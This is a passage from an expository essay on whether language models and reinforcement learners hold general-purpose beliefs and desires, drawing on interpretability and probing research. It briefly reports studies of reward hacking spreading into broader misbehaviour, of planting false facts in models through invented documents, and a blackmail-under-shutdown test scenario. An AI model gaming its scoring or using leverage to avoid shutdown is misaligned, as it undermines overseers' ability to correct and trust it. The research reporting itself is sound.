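Real agents rarely meet the third assumption, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent always failed at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment. The model's average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything about their situation.

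The theorem shows less about general-purpose beliefs than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves that an agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem would also apply to a machine that looked up the best action for every goal and situation in an enormous table, although this machine would have only dedicated links and no separate beliefs or desires. Such a table would soon become too big to store, which is a good reason to expect a capable agent to work some other way. But that reason rests on the table's size and isn't part of the proof, so someone still has to test what a particular system does when its task changes.

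### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran such a test on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They wrote each Manhattan taxi journey as a string of symbols giving its starting point, destination and turns, such as "north" or "south-west". The networks learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map. One learned from the shortest routes between places, another from slightly altered shortest routes, and a third from random wandering.

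All three networks did very well at first. At least 96% of the routes they produced were drivable, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time for trips that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then added detours. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a different legal one, and the network had to continue from there. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to about two-thirds. With a 10% chance, it fell below one in ten. The training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance per turn should disrupt about a third of trips. The network therefore seems to have failed on nearly every trip with even one detour.

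The network that had learned from random wandering coped much better, completing 97% of its trips even when half its turns were random detours. It had far more training data than the shortest-route network, but so did a network of the same size that learned from altered shortest routes, and that one did about as badly as the shortest-route network. The variety of the routes probably made the difference. The wandering network had learned somewhat like Tolman's unfed rats, which explored the whole maze.

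Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had no coherent map. When they tried to draw the street plan implied by its routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The network also often allowed different onward routes from the same corner depending on which route had led there.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering network's internals and disagreed. They found an accurate map of nearly all the intersections and most of the streets. When they altered the network's record of where the taxi was, its next turn usually suited the new position. They attribute its errors mainly to losing track of the taxi's position, especially late in a long trip when the destination is still far away. Repeatedly correcting its record of the position raised its success on their version of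 the detour test from 63% to 72%. This removed only about a quarter of the failures, so losing track of the position may not be the whole problem. The network's design also matters, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers do substantially better on the taxi task.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network represents the direction of the destination separately from which turns are legal. When they removed the part that represents direction, the network still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations. This separation resembles the division between belief-like and desire-like states, and the network uses one map to reach thousands of destinations. But its only goals are destinations in Manhattan. The shortest-route networks also represented direction, but their maps were poor, which fits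 the collapse in their performance after a detour.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton's laws could be used to make the same predictions and also to solve new problems, such as calculating how hard the sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict the planets' positions could also solve such new problems.

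Researchers trained an AI model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had never encountered. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on a new task. They gave it the true force on each planet in our solar system at 1% of the points along the orbits, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

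Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force depend on a single mass and not on distance. The same search did find Newton's law in the answers of a simple method that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, so the data and the search program were good enough to recover the law.

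They also tried a small version of the test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most results were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text. But nobody told the models that the numbers were forces, so they first had to recognize that the law was relevant. In this way the result resembles Wason's card problem, where people fail to apply a rule they understand.

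The orbit result has drawn two replies. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. When researchers repeated the experiment on our solar system, they could read roughly correct forces from the original network for several planets on which the fine-tuned one failed. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network predicted a force that pointed the wrong way. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts that an ordinary transformer doesn't learn Newton's laws but shows that it can with simple changes to its design. One change encourages it to represent nearby positions in similar ways, and another limits how much of the past it can use.

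The objection about fine-tuning is a good reason not to say that the original network had no information about forces. It matters less for whether the network had anything like a general-purpose belief. Even if a researcher can extract the information, that doesn't show that the network can use it for a new task, and here the network seems to have lost the information while learning the new task.

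Some learning does carry over. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on moves from the board game Othello, then trained them to tell which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned the game was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. The networks often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the legal next moves right. They had apparently kept what mattered for predicting moves, much as a frog might register only what matters for catching flies.

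### Facts that work in one direction

Language models learn from a far wider range of text, but they can still fail to reuse a fact. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models that had learned "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. Suppose a model learns from its training text that the owner of the corner shop is Mr Okafor. It gives his name when asked who owns the shop, but it may be unable to answer when asked what Mr Okafor owns.

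Asking a model to reverse a statement is a fair test only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". If the shop is green, it doesn't follow that anything green is the shop. But "owns" and "is owned by" can state the same fact, so someone who believes that fact should be able to use it in either direction. People also have mild trouble using what they know in both directions. Many language learners can say what a foreign word means but can't produce the word when they need it.

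Changes to training can remove the failure. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide words throughout a sentence and train the model to fill them in. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the answer to the reversed question during training. In the example, it would need practice at filling in the shop as well as the owner. Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the models' internal states and found little sign of a single representation that worked in both directions. The models seemed to have stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries, which means a model can pass the reversal test by having two links instead of one belief.

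### Joining two facts

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model may have learned these two facts from unrelated texts, so to answer, it has to recall the number 86 and use it to find the element.

Suppose a model is asked which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. If the model can write out its reasoning, it can write that Tesla died at 86, read that sentence, and then answer a simple question about element 86. If it has to answer at once, it must find and use the number internally.

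A model can immediately give the correct answer to a question that depends on two facts without having combined them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "United States" just because that phrase often appears near Johansson's name. They therefore left out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training.

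Invented facts give researchers even more control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching made-up facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models could recall each fact perfectly, and they did well on new questions that combined two of the facts if they could write out their reasoning first. They did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

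Newer models do better on real facts. Redwood Research found in early 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could immediately answer 60% of questions that joined two facts and 34% of those that joined three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5. Few texts would mention Tesla and radon together, so simple shortcuts probably don't explain most of these successes. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the best ones can reliably follow chains of five or six links without written reasoning. That test measures how well models keep track of data along a chain, which need not involve joining facts they learned separately.

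Smaller models often fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the text they are given. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, then matched each person with another born in the same year. To say when one of the second group was born, a model had to find the matching person and then that person's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the best models with 8 billion adjustable values were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added some unrelated text.

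Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether models could join two facts through an item that had never linked facts in a training question. In the Tesla example, the model would have practised many two-step questions, but none that went through the number 86. Standard transformers answered almost none of the test questions. Zhang and Chen then designed a network that processes each question twice and passes the linking item to the second round in the same form as a written word. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When Zhang and Chen trained the network to predict every word, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

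These failures are weaker evidence against general-purpose beliefs than they may seem. Most people would also answer the Tesla question in two steps, perhaps saying "86" to themselves. A model that writes down the number and then uses it has combined two facts itself, and if the facts are invented, it can't have found the combination in its training text. The model and its written notes together therefore pass a demanding test of recombination. But a stored fact can help with written reasoning only if the model writes it down. Immediate answers are better evidence of whether stored facts affect one another when nothing in the text prompts the model to recall them.

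### Planting a false fact

If Ines reads that the shop now shuts at five, all her plans that depend on its closing time should change. Researchers can test whether a language model adjusts in the same way by replacing one fact in the model and then asking it about others that depend on that fact. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues called the changes to these dependent facts "ripple effects".

Early editing methods altered a few of an AI model's internal numerical values to change how it completed a particular sentence. If the model has stored related facts separately, such an edit can change its answer to one question without changing its answers to related ones. The edited model might then answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still give directions to it from the Louvre in Paris.

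Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of planting a false fact, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to state the fact as persuasively as possible in the model's instructions. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits the model's weights directly. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

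One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would use it in distant tasks by having it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. None of these tasks is a direct question about the right temperature, but a model that had absorbed the false fact should assume hotter ovens in all three.

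The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four rounds of conversation.

| Method | Use in distant tasks | Resistance to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Good, except for the most absurd facts | Poor |
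| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor |
| Invented documents | Good, except for the most absurd facts | Good, except for some of the most absurd facts |

Training on invented documents was the only method that did well on both kinds of test. Models trained this way often argued back and cited supporting details from the documents. AlphaEdit often updated one consequence of a fact but left the rest unchanged. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether the model kept the planted fact.

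A model can also use a planted fact in one setting and not in another. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were inconsistent in much the same way.

The results on distant tasks are impressive, but they may overstate how far the model applied the fact by itself. Slocum and colleagues wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences. Some of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well have discussed bakery safety or worn-out equipment. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the method worked so well, as one would expect if the documents supplied some of the connections.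 Still, writing code for an oven is a very different task from continuing a news article. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* provides a stricter test of whether models can combine facts, because its models had to join facts they had learned separately. They could do this only when they wrote out their reasoning.

Later work has found further limits. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of their instructions. This worked better than just stating the facts, but the models still abandoned them when someone argued against them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites two studies as evidence that training on invented documents damages a model's other abilities and makes its preferences less coherent.

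A belief should also affect what its owner learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate it with misconduct in general. The bad behaviour doesn't spread if researchers tell the model during this training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable. Jose and Stastny instead used invented documents to teach models that reward hacking was acceptable before the models learned to do it. The models spoke approvingly of reward hacking, but their bad behaviour still spread. The documents had apparently changed what the models said about reward hacking without replacing the older association with misconduct, which still shaped how they learned from doing it. Invented documents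 did have predictable effects on later learning when they added a new association instead of replacing an old one.

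## Evidence from inside language models

A model that passes the reversal test may have either one or two records of who owns the shop, and its answers alone can't show which. Coda-Forno and colleagues had to examine their models' internal states to find out. Researchers can examine a language model much more thoroughly than an animal's brain, because they can record every number the model computes, change any of them and run the model on the same sentence again.

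### Probes and interventions

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. These numbers, called activations, differ from one text to the next. The weights, which control the updating, stay fixed after training. At the last layer, the model converts the activations into a probability for each possible next word.

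A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, researchers might run thousands of both through it, record the activations at one layer and train a probe to classify each sentence from its activations. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total is above zero. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that usually goes with truth.

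The model may never use this information. A detective could tell from the mud on Ines's boots that she had walked by the river, but Ines doesn't need the mud to remember where she has been. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations partway through the layers, let the later layers run as usual, and check whether the output changes as it should if the model relied on that information.

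In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compared different kinds of truth probe. The probes classified new sentences with similar accuracy, but some identified directions in the model's activations that affected its true-or-false answers more than others. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on the direction the probe identifies.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

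In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it matches the facts on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
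- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

They had already found in 2023 that some probes failed badly on coherence. These probes were good at telling true sentences from false ones, but often did no better than guessing once the sentences contained "not".

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found two directions in the activations that carry information about truth. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the sentence contains "not". The table uses invented numbers to show how this can mislead a probe.

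| Sentence | First direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" could learn to use the sum, which is right only for the first two sentences. It would count both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. A probe that used only the first direction would get all four right. The incoherence would then be in the probe, not the model, so a probe's failure is also only weak evidence that a model has no coherent representation of truth.

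Uniformity is relevant to general-purpose beliefs because it lets one procedure work with many facts. If a model marked truth one way for geography and another for chemistry, any process that used facts from both subjects would have to handle both codes. But Slocum and colleagues found that when planted facts contradicted basic knowledge of the world, the model represented them differently from what it had learned in the ordinary way.

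Meeting the standard of use doesn't establish that a belief is general-purpose, because the standard sets no minimum number of uses. A model could have an accurate, coherent and uniform signal for truth that affects its output only when someone asks "true or false?" To show that a representation is general-purpose, an experimenter has to make one change to it and find the right effects in many different tasks.

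### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". It could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

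Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when a text involves a particular thing or idea. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. The word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, these features led the model to answer "Austin". Dallas was also linked directly to Austin, so the model seems to have used that association as well as the two steps.

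The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". The later part of the process apparently finds the capital of whatever place it is given. This is good evidence of recombination, since few training texts would have contained a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas followed by the answer "Constantinople".

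But every question asked for a capital, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Texas features would also help the model name the state's governor or plan a drive across it. Lindsey and colleagues also said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Features shared across languages

In the same study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the features for smallness and for opposites were the same in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

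Sharing features across languages reduces how much a model has to store, as does storing facts separately from goals. With shared features, a model that can discuss 1,000 facts in 20 languages needs 1,000 entries instead of 20,000. The experiment on opposites suggests that the model shares at least some of its knowledge across languages. It doesn't show that the model shares most of it, because "small" and "hot" are among the most common words in any language.

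### The workspace study

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one representation could serve many tasks. The researchers worked at Anthropic and studied the company's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience, where it means a small, shared store that many otherwise separate brain processes can draw on.

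They began by looking for representations that the model was ready to put into words. For each word in its vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing that word, either next or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts, which separates a general readiness to use a word from whatever happens to prompt it in one context. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the result is:

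score of a word = w · (J × h)

Here h is the list of activations, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the last layer, and w is the pattern at the last layer that produces the word. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these word patterns can account for.

They could also swap one word pattern for another. Suppose the activations have a strength of 5 in the "spider" pattern and 1 in the "ant" pattern. A swap makes these 1 and 5 and changes nothing else. A swap at double strength moves each number twice as far, to −3 and 9. When the model had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping spider for ant changed its answer from 8 to 6, although the question didn't contain the word "spider". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet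 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues then made the same swap, replacing France with China, in questions about France's capital, main language and continent. All three answers changed to match China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four kinds of question about each. The answer that matched the swap became the model's most likely answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

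The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They failed mainly where the word pattern had been weak beforehand, so the model may have been using another representation that the lens missed. The totals also don't show how often one swap changed all four answers, which would be the most direct evidence that the four questions used a single representation.

Swapping France for China changes which country the model is processing, but not the information it has about either country. The experiment is therefore better evidence of recombination than of general-purpose beliefs. Another experiment came closer to testing for belief, because the model had to register a fact about a particular text. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language, then swapped that language for another while it was processing the question. The table shows what happened with one Spanish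 passage.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
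| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers to the first four types of question changed on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The pattern for "Spanish" was present in all six tasks, so a probe would have found it in each, but the model depended on it in only four.

Stich's linguist shows a similar division, since the grammar stored in her brain guided her speech but had no effect on her theories. The comparison is imperfect because Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the words of the question. When the model continued the passage, it could still have taken the language from the passage itself.

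A counting experiment avoided this problem. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has used. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of the count in the J-space during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position didn't change where Claude broke the line. When they asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

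The count that controls line breaks therefore looks like a special-purpose state. The model can use the same information for other purposes, but apparently by forming a second representation when a question requires one. So it is risky to call a piece of information general-purpose or special-purpose without specifying which representation is meant.

### What the J-space leaves out

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer. Much of the rest concerns grammar and other routine matters, but some of it carries information about the same ideas as the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the hidden step in 90 two-step questions without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger outside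 part did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space.

They then removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across many layers, the model could hardly answer any two-step questions. Its summaries, translations and analogies also became worse than those of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5. But it could still judge whether a review was favourable, recognise ungrammatical sentences, pick answers out of a passage and do well on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

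The damaged model did much better at mathematics when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, much like the models that could combine invented facts only in writing.

About 25 word patterns are active in the model's J-space at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. After reading a list of unrelated words, the model had only about six of them in its J-space, and one or two at any single layer. If this estimate is right, a model can silently combine only a few separate ideas at once, however many facts it has stored.

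### Replications and rival explanations

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, contributed a review to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He and two colleagues had repeated several of the original paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from another company. Their tests with several languages succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thought the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to the weaker model.

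On two-step questions, Nanda's team changed Qwen's answers more effectively by swapping its internal pattern for the answer than by swapping the one for the hidden intermediate step. A simple explanation, which Nanda had already considered, is that a model might get Paris by adding a pattern for "capital city" to a general representation of "Frenchness", without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping France for China would then change the answer partly because the pattern for France already resembles the one for Paris.

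Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation for Claude, because swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Even if the explanation were right, it would be stronger evidence against step-by-step reasoning than against general-purpose representation, because the model could still add the same pattern for Frenchness to "capital", "language" or "continent".

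The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues raise a different problem in the same commentary. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the last: that a model has a set of widely available representations, that these form one connected stream, and that the stream is a global workspace in the full sense, which coordinates many specialised systems. They think the study strongly supports the first claim but leaves the second uncertain. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between the two groups.

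The model would then have something like Hurley's islands of practical rationality. Butlin and colleagues add that the lens may make the representations look more alike than they are. It selects patterns that can influence many later words, so wide influence is partly what we would expect it to find.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, are more favourable. They regard the study as a landmark and think the J-space meets their condition of global availability, meaning that the model can select a piece of information and use it flexibly. They also point out a difference from the brain, where loops of activity can keep a thought going. A language model's activations pass through the layers once for each word it produces, so it can prolong a line of thought only by producing more words.

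### From concepts to propositions

A list of active words isn't enough to identify a belief. If the lens yields "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model may still not represent spiders as having eight legs. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers pursue propositional interpretability, which aims to explain an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. He imagined a method that would keep a running log of the system's most important attitudes.

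He had a practical reason for this. A system that believes a disaster has happened and a system that wants one may both have the concept "disaster" active, but only the second is likely to cause one. He also suggested that a system's activations hold the attitudes it is currently using, while its weights hold the beliefs it isn't. Ines still believes that the shop closes at six when she is thinking about something else, so a theory of belief has to account for beliefs that aren't in use as well as those that are.

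One objection concerns binding, the joining of concepts into a proposition. Tsvetkov, in the draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, argues that a probe may assemble a proposition that the network never does. Her example is a network trained on Othello moves. Probes could decode from its activations whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc, and Chalmers took this as evidence that the network represented propositions about the board. Tsvetkov replies that the network might register the squares and the colours separately, with only the probe combining them.

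The objection is sound against evidence from probes alone, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own lens. Interventions can answer the objection. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models texts about several people and the places they lived. They found patterns that appeared to tie each person to the right place, and when they swapped these patterns, the models changed their answers about who lived where. If the models had represented only a loose collection of names and places, there would have been no such patterns to swap. This shows binding for simple facts in short texts, but more complicated propositions may be harder to bind.

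Identifying the attitude is harder still. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model answered, the lens detected words including "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words alone don't show whether they reflected a plan, a temptation, a danger the model had noticed in the story or just the subject matter. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the J-space. The model had the idea available without believing that there was an orange anywhere.

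A general-purpose belief must therefore be widely available within a system, but ideas that the system is only imagining or considering can be widely available too. To count as belief-like, a state must also be treated as true: the system must rely on it when choosing what to do and correct it when the evidence changes. The Spanish passages provide some evidence of this reliance, since several answers depended on what the model had registered about the text. They don't show that the model would retain that information over time.

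### Beliefs that change with the context

It is uncertain whether a model keeps such a record, because a small change of wording can affect what it represents. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage, it produced an adjective where the grammar called for one, but "adjective" didn't appear in its J-space. The word appeared there when they instead asked what part of speech came next. This change suits the task. Ines, too, might not think about grammar until someone asks her about it.

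Other changes look less like a shift of attention. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model can represent a claim as true at the start of a conversation and as false by the end, or the reverse. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that such instability makes it harder to attribute beliefs to models than to people or animals. Language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a researcher who finds that a model represents a claim as true may have found only that the claim is true in the story the model is helping to tell.

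People also play roles, and an actor who says on stage that a shop never closes still knows when it is really open. There is a little evidence that a model may likewise keep something like a representation of the real facts while it plays a part. When Claude spoke as another character, Gurnee and colleagues found traces in its J-space that marked its responses as fictional. They didn't find these in the same model before its training as an assistant. But a model can mark a speech as fictional without keeping its other beliefs unchanged.

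*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether one hidden belief, inferred from some of a model's outputs, can predict its other outputs and decisions, including decisions in subjects or settings that weren't used to infer it. This is a reasonable test of stability, because a belief that changed with every question would predict very little. The paper concludes that attributing belief-like qualities to language models can be a useful abstraction.

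Predicting a model's behaviour accurately doesn't establish that one representation is behind all of it. A model with separate records of a fact for answering questions, giving advice and placing bets would be just as predictable if training had made the records agree. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by altering one record inside the model and checking whether its answers, advice and bets all changed.

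## Tests of desire-like states in AI systems

A belief is general-purpose if a creature can use one record of a fact for many goals. A desire is general-purpose if the creature can use anything it knows to satisfy it, including facts and methods it never learned in connection with that goal. If Ines wants milk and the shop has shut, she can ask a neighbour, drive to a petrol station, or ask her sister, who will pass a supermarket on the way over, to buy some.

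An experimenter can test for a general-purpose desire by keeping the goal the same and taking away the usual means. A machine with such a desire should find other means without retraining, in tasks unlike those its developers trained it on. Few experiments on AI systems do exactly this, and many start with the simpler question of whether the system has any goals at all.

### Acting for later results

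In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) proposes an answer to that simpler question, starting from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in response to that state because doing so gets it food. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the state's link to red pellets helps explain why the bird learned to peck.

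Butlin objects that this theory also implies that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, is an agent. AlexNet learned to output "panda" when it was in an internal state associated with pandas, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. During training it received the correct label after every picture, and its outputs didn't affect which picture came next.

In reinforcement learning, a program receives only a score after each move, and its moves affect what it faces next. To do well, it has to learn that a move that scores nothing now may be worth making for what it leads to. One common method, Q-learning, stores a value for each move in each situation and corrects it after the move in the direction of this error:

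error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the move it has just made, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best move it can make next. The number γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program can either open a door, which scores nothing but lets it take a prize worth 10 on its next move, or pick up a coin, which scores 1 and ends the game. With practice, the stored value of opening the door approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the program learns to open the door instead of taking the coin. The stone gained value in much the same way in Lind's simulated ravens.

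Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, an agent is a system that has learned to choose some of its outputs in response to its inputs, through a process that meets two conditions. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the process, and the process must have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

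Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history. Someone could train a second program to copy a reinforcement learner by showing it the move the learner would make in every situation. The copy would behave exactly like the original, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training took no account of what its moves led to. History matters less for whether a desire is general-purpose, since the copy would pass and fail the same behavioural tests as the original.

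Two programs that Butlin counts as agents, DQN and R-Max, show that a system can have agency without much generality. DQN learned to play Atari video games as well as people do, using only the screen image and the score. Its developers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one when they trained it on another. R-Max, unlike DQN, stores its facts separately from its goals. It keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how rewarding each situation is, then looks several steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. If someone changed the second table, R-Max could immediately use everything in the first to pursue the new goal.

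### The program that ran past the coin

Even when a program clearly has a goal in Butlin's sense, its behaviour may not show what the goal is. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still got past the obstacles well, so it hadn't simply become confused.

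Before the coin was moved, at least three explanations fitted the program's success: it wanted the coin, it wanted to reach the end of the level, or it had learned only to move right and jump over obstacles. Its behavior in the new levels is strong evidence against the first explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two. A level where the route to the right-hand end began with a long walk to the left would help distinguish them. A program that wanted to reach the end, and could plan, would go left, while one with only a habit of moving right would end up against a wall.

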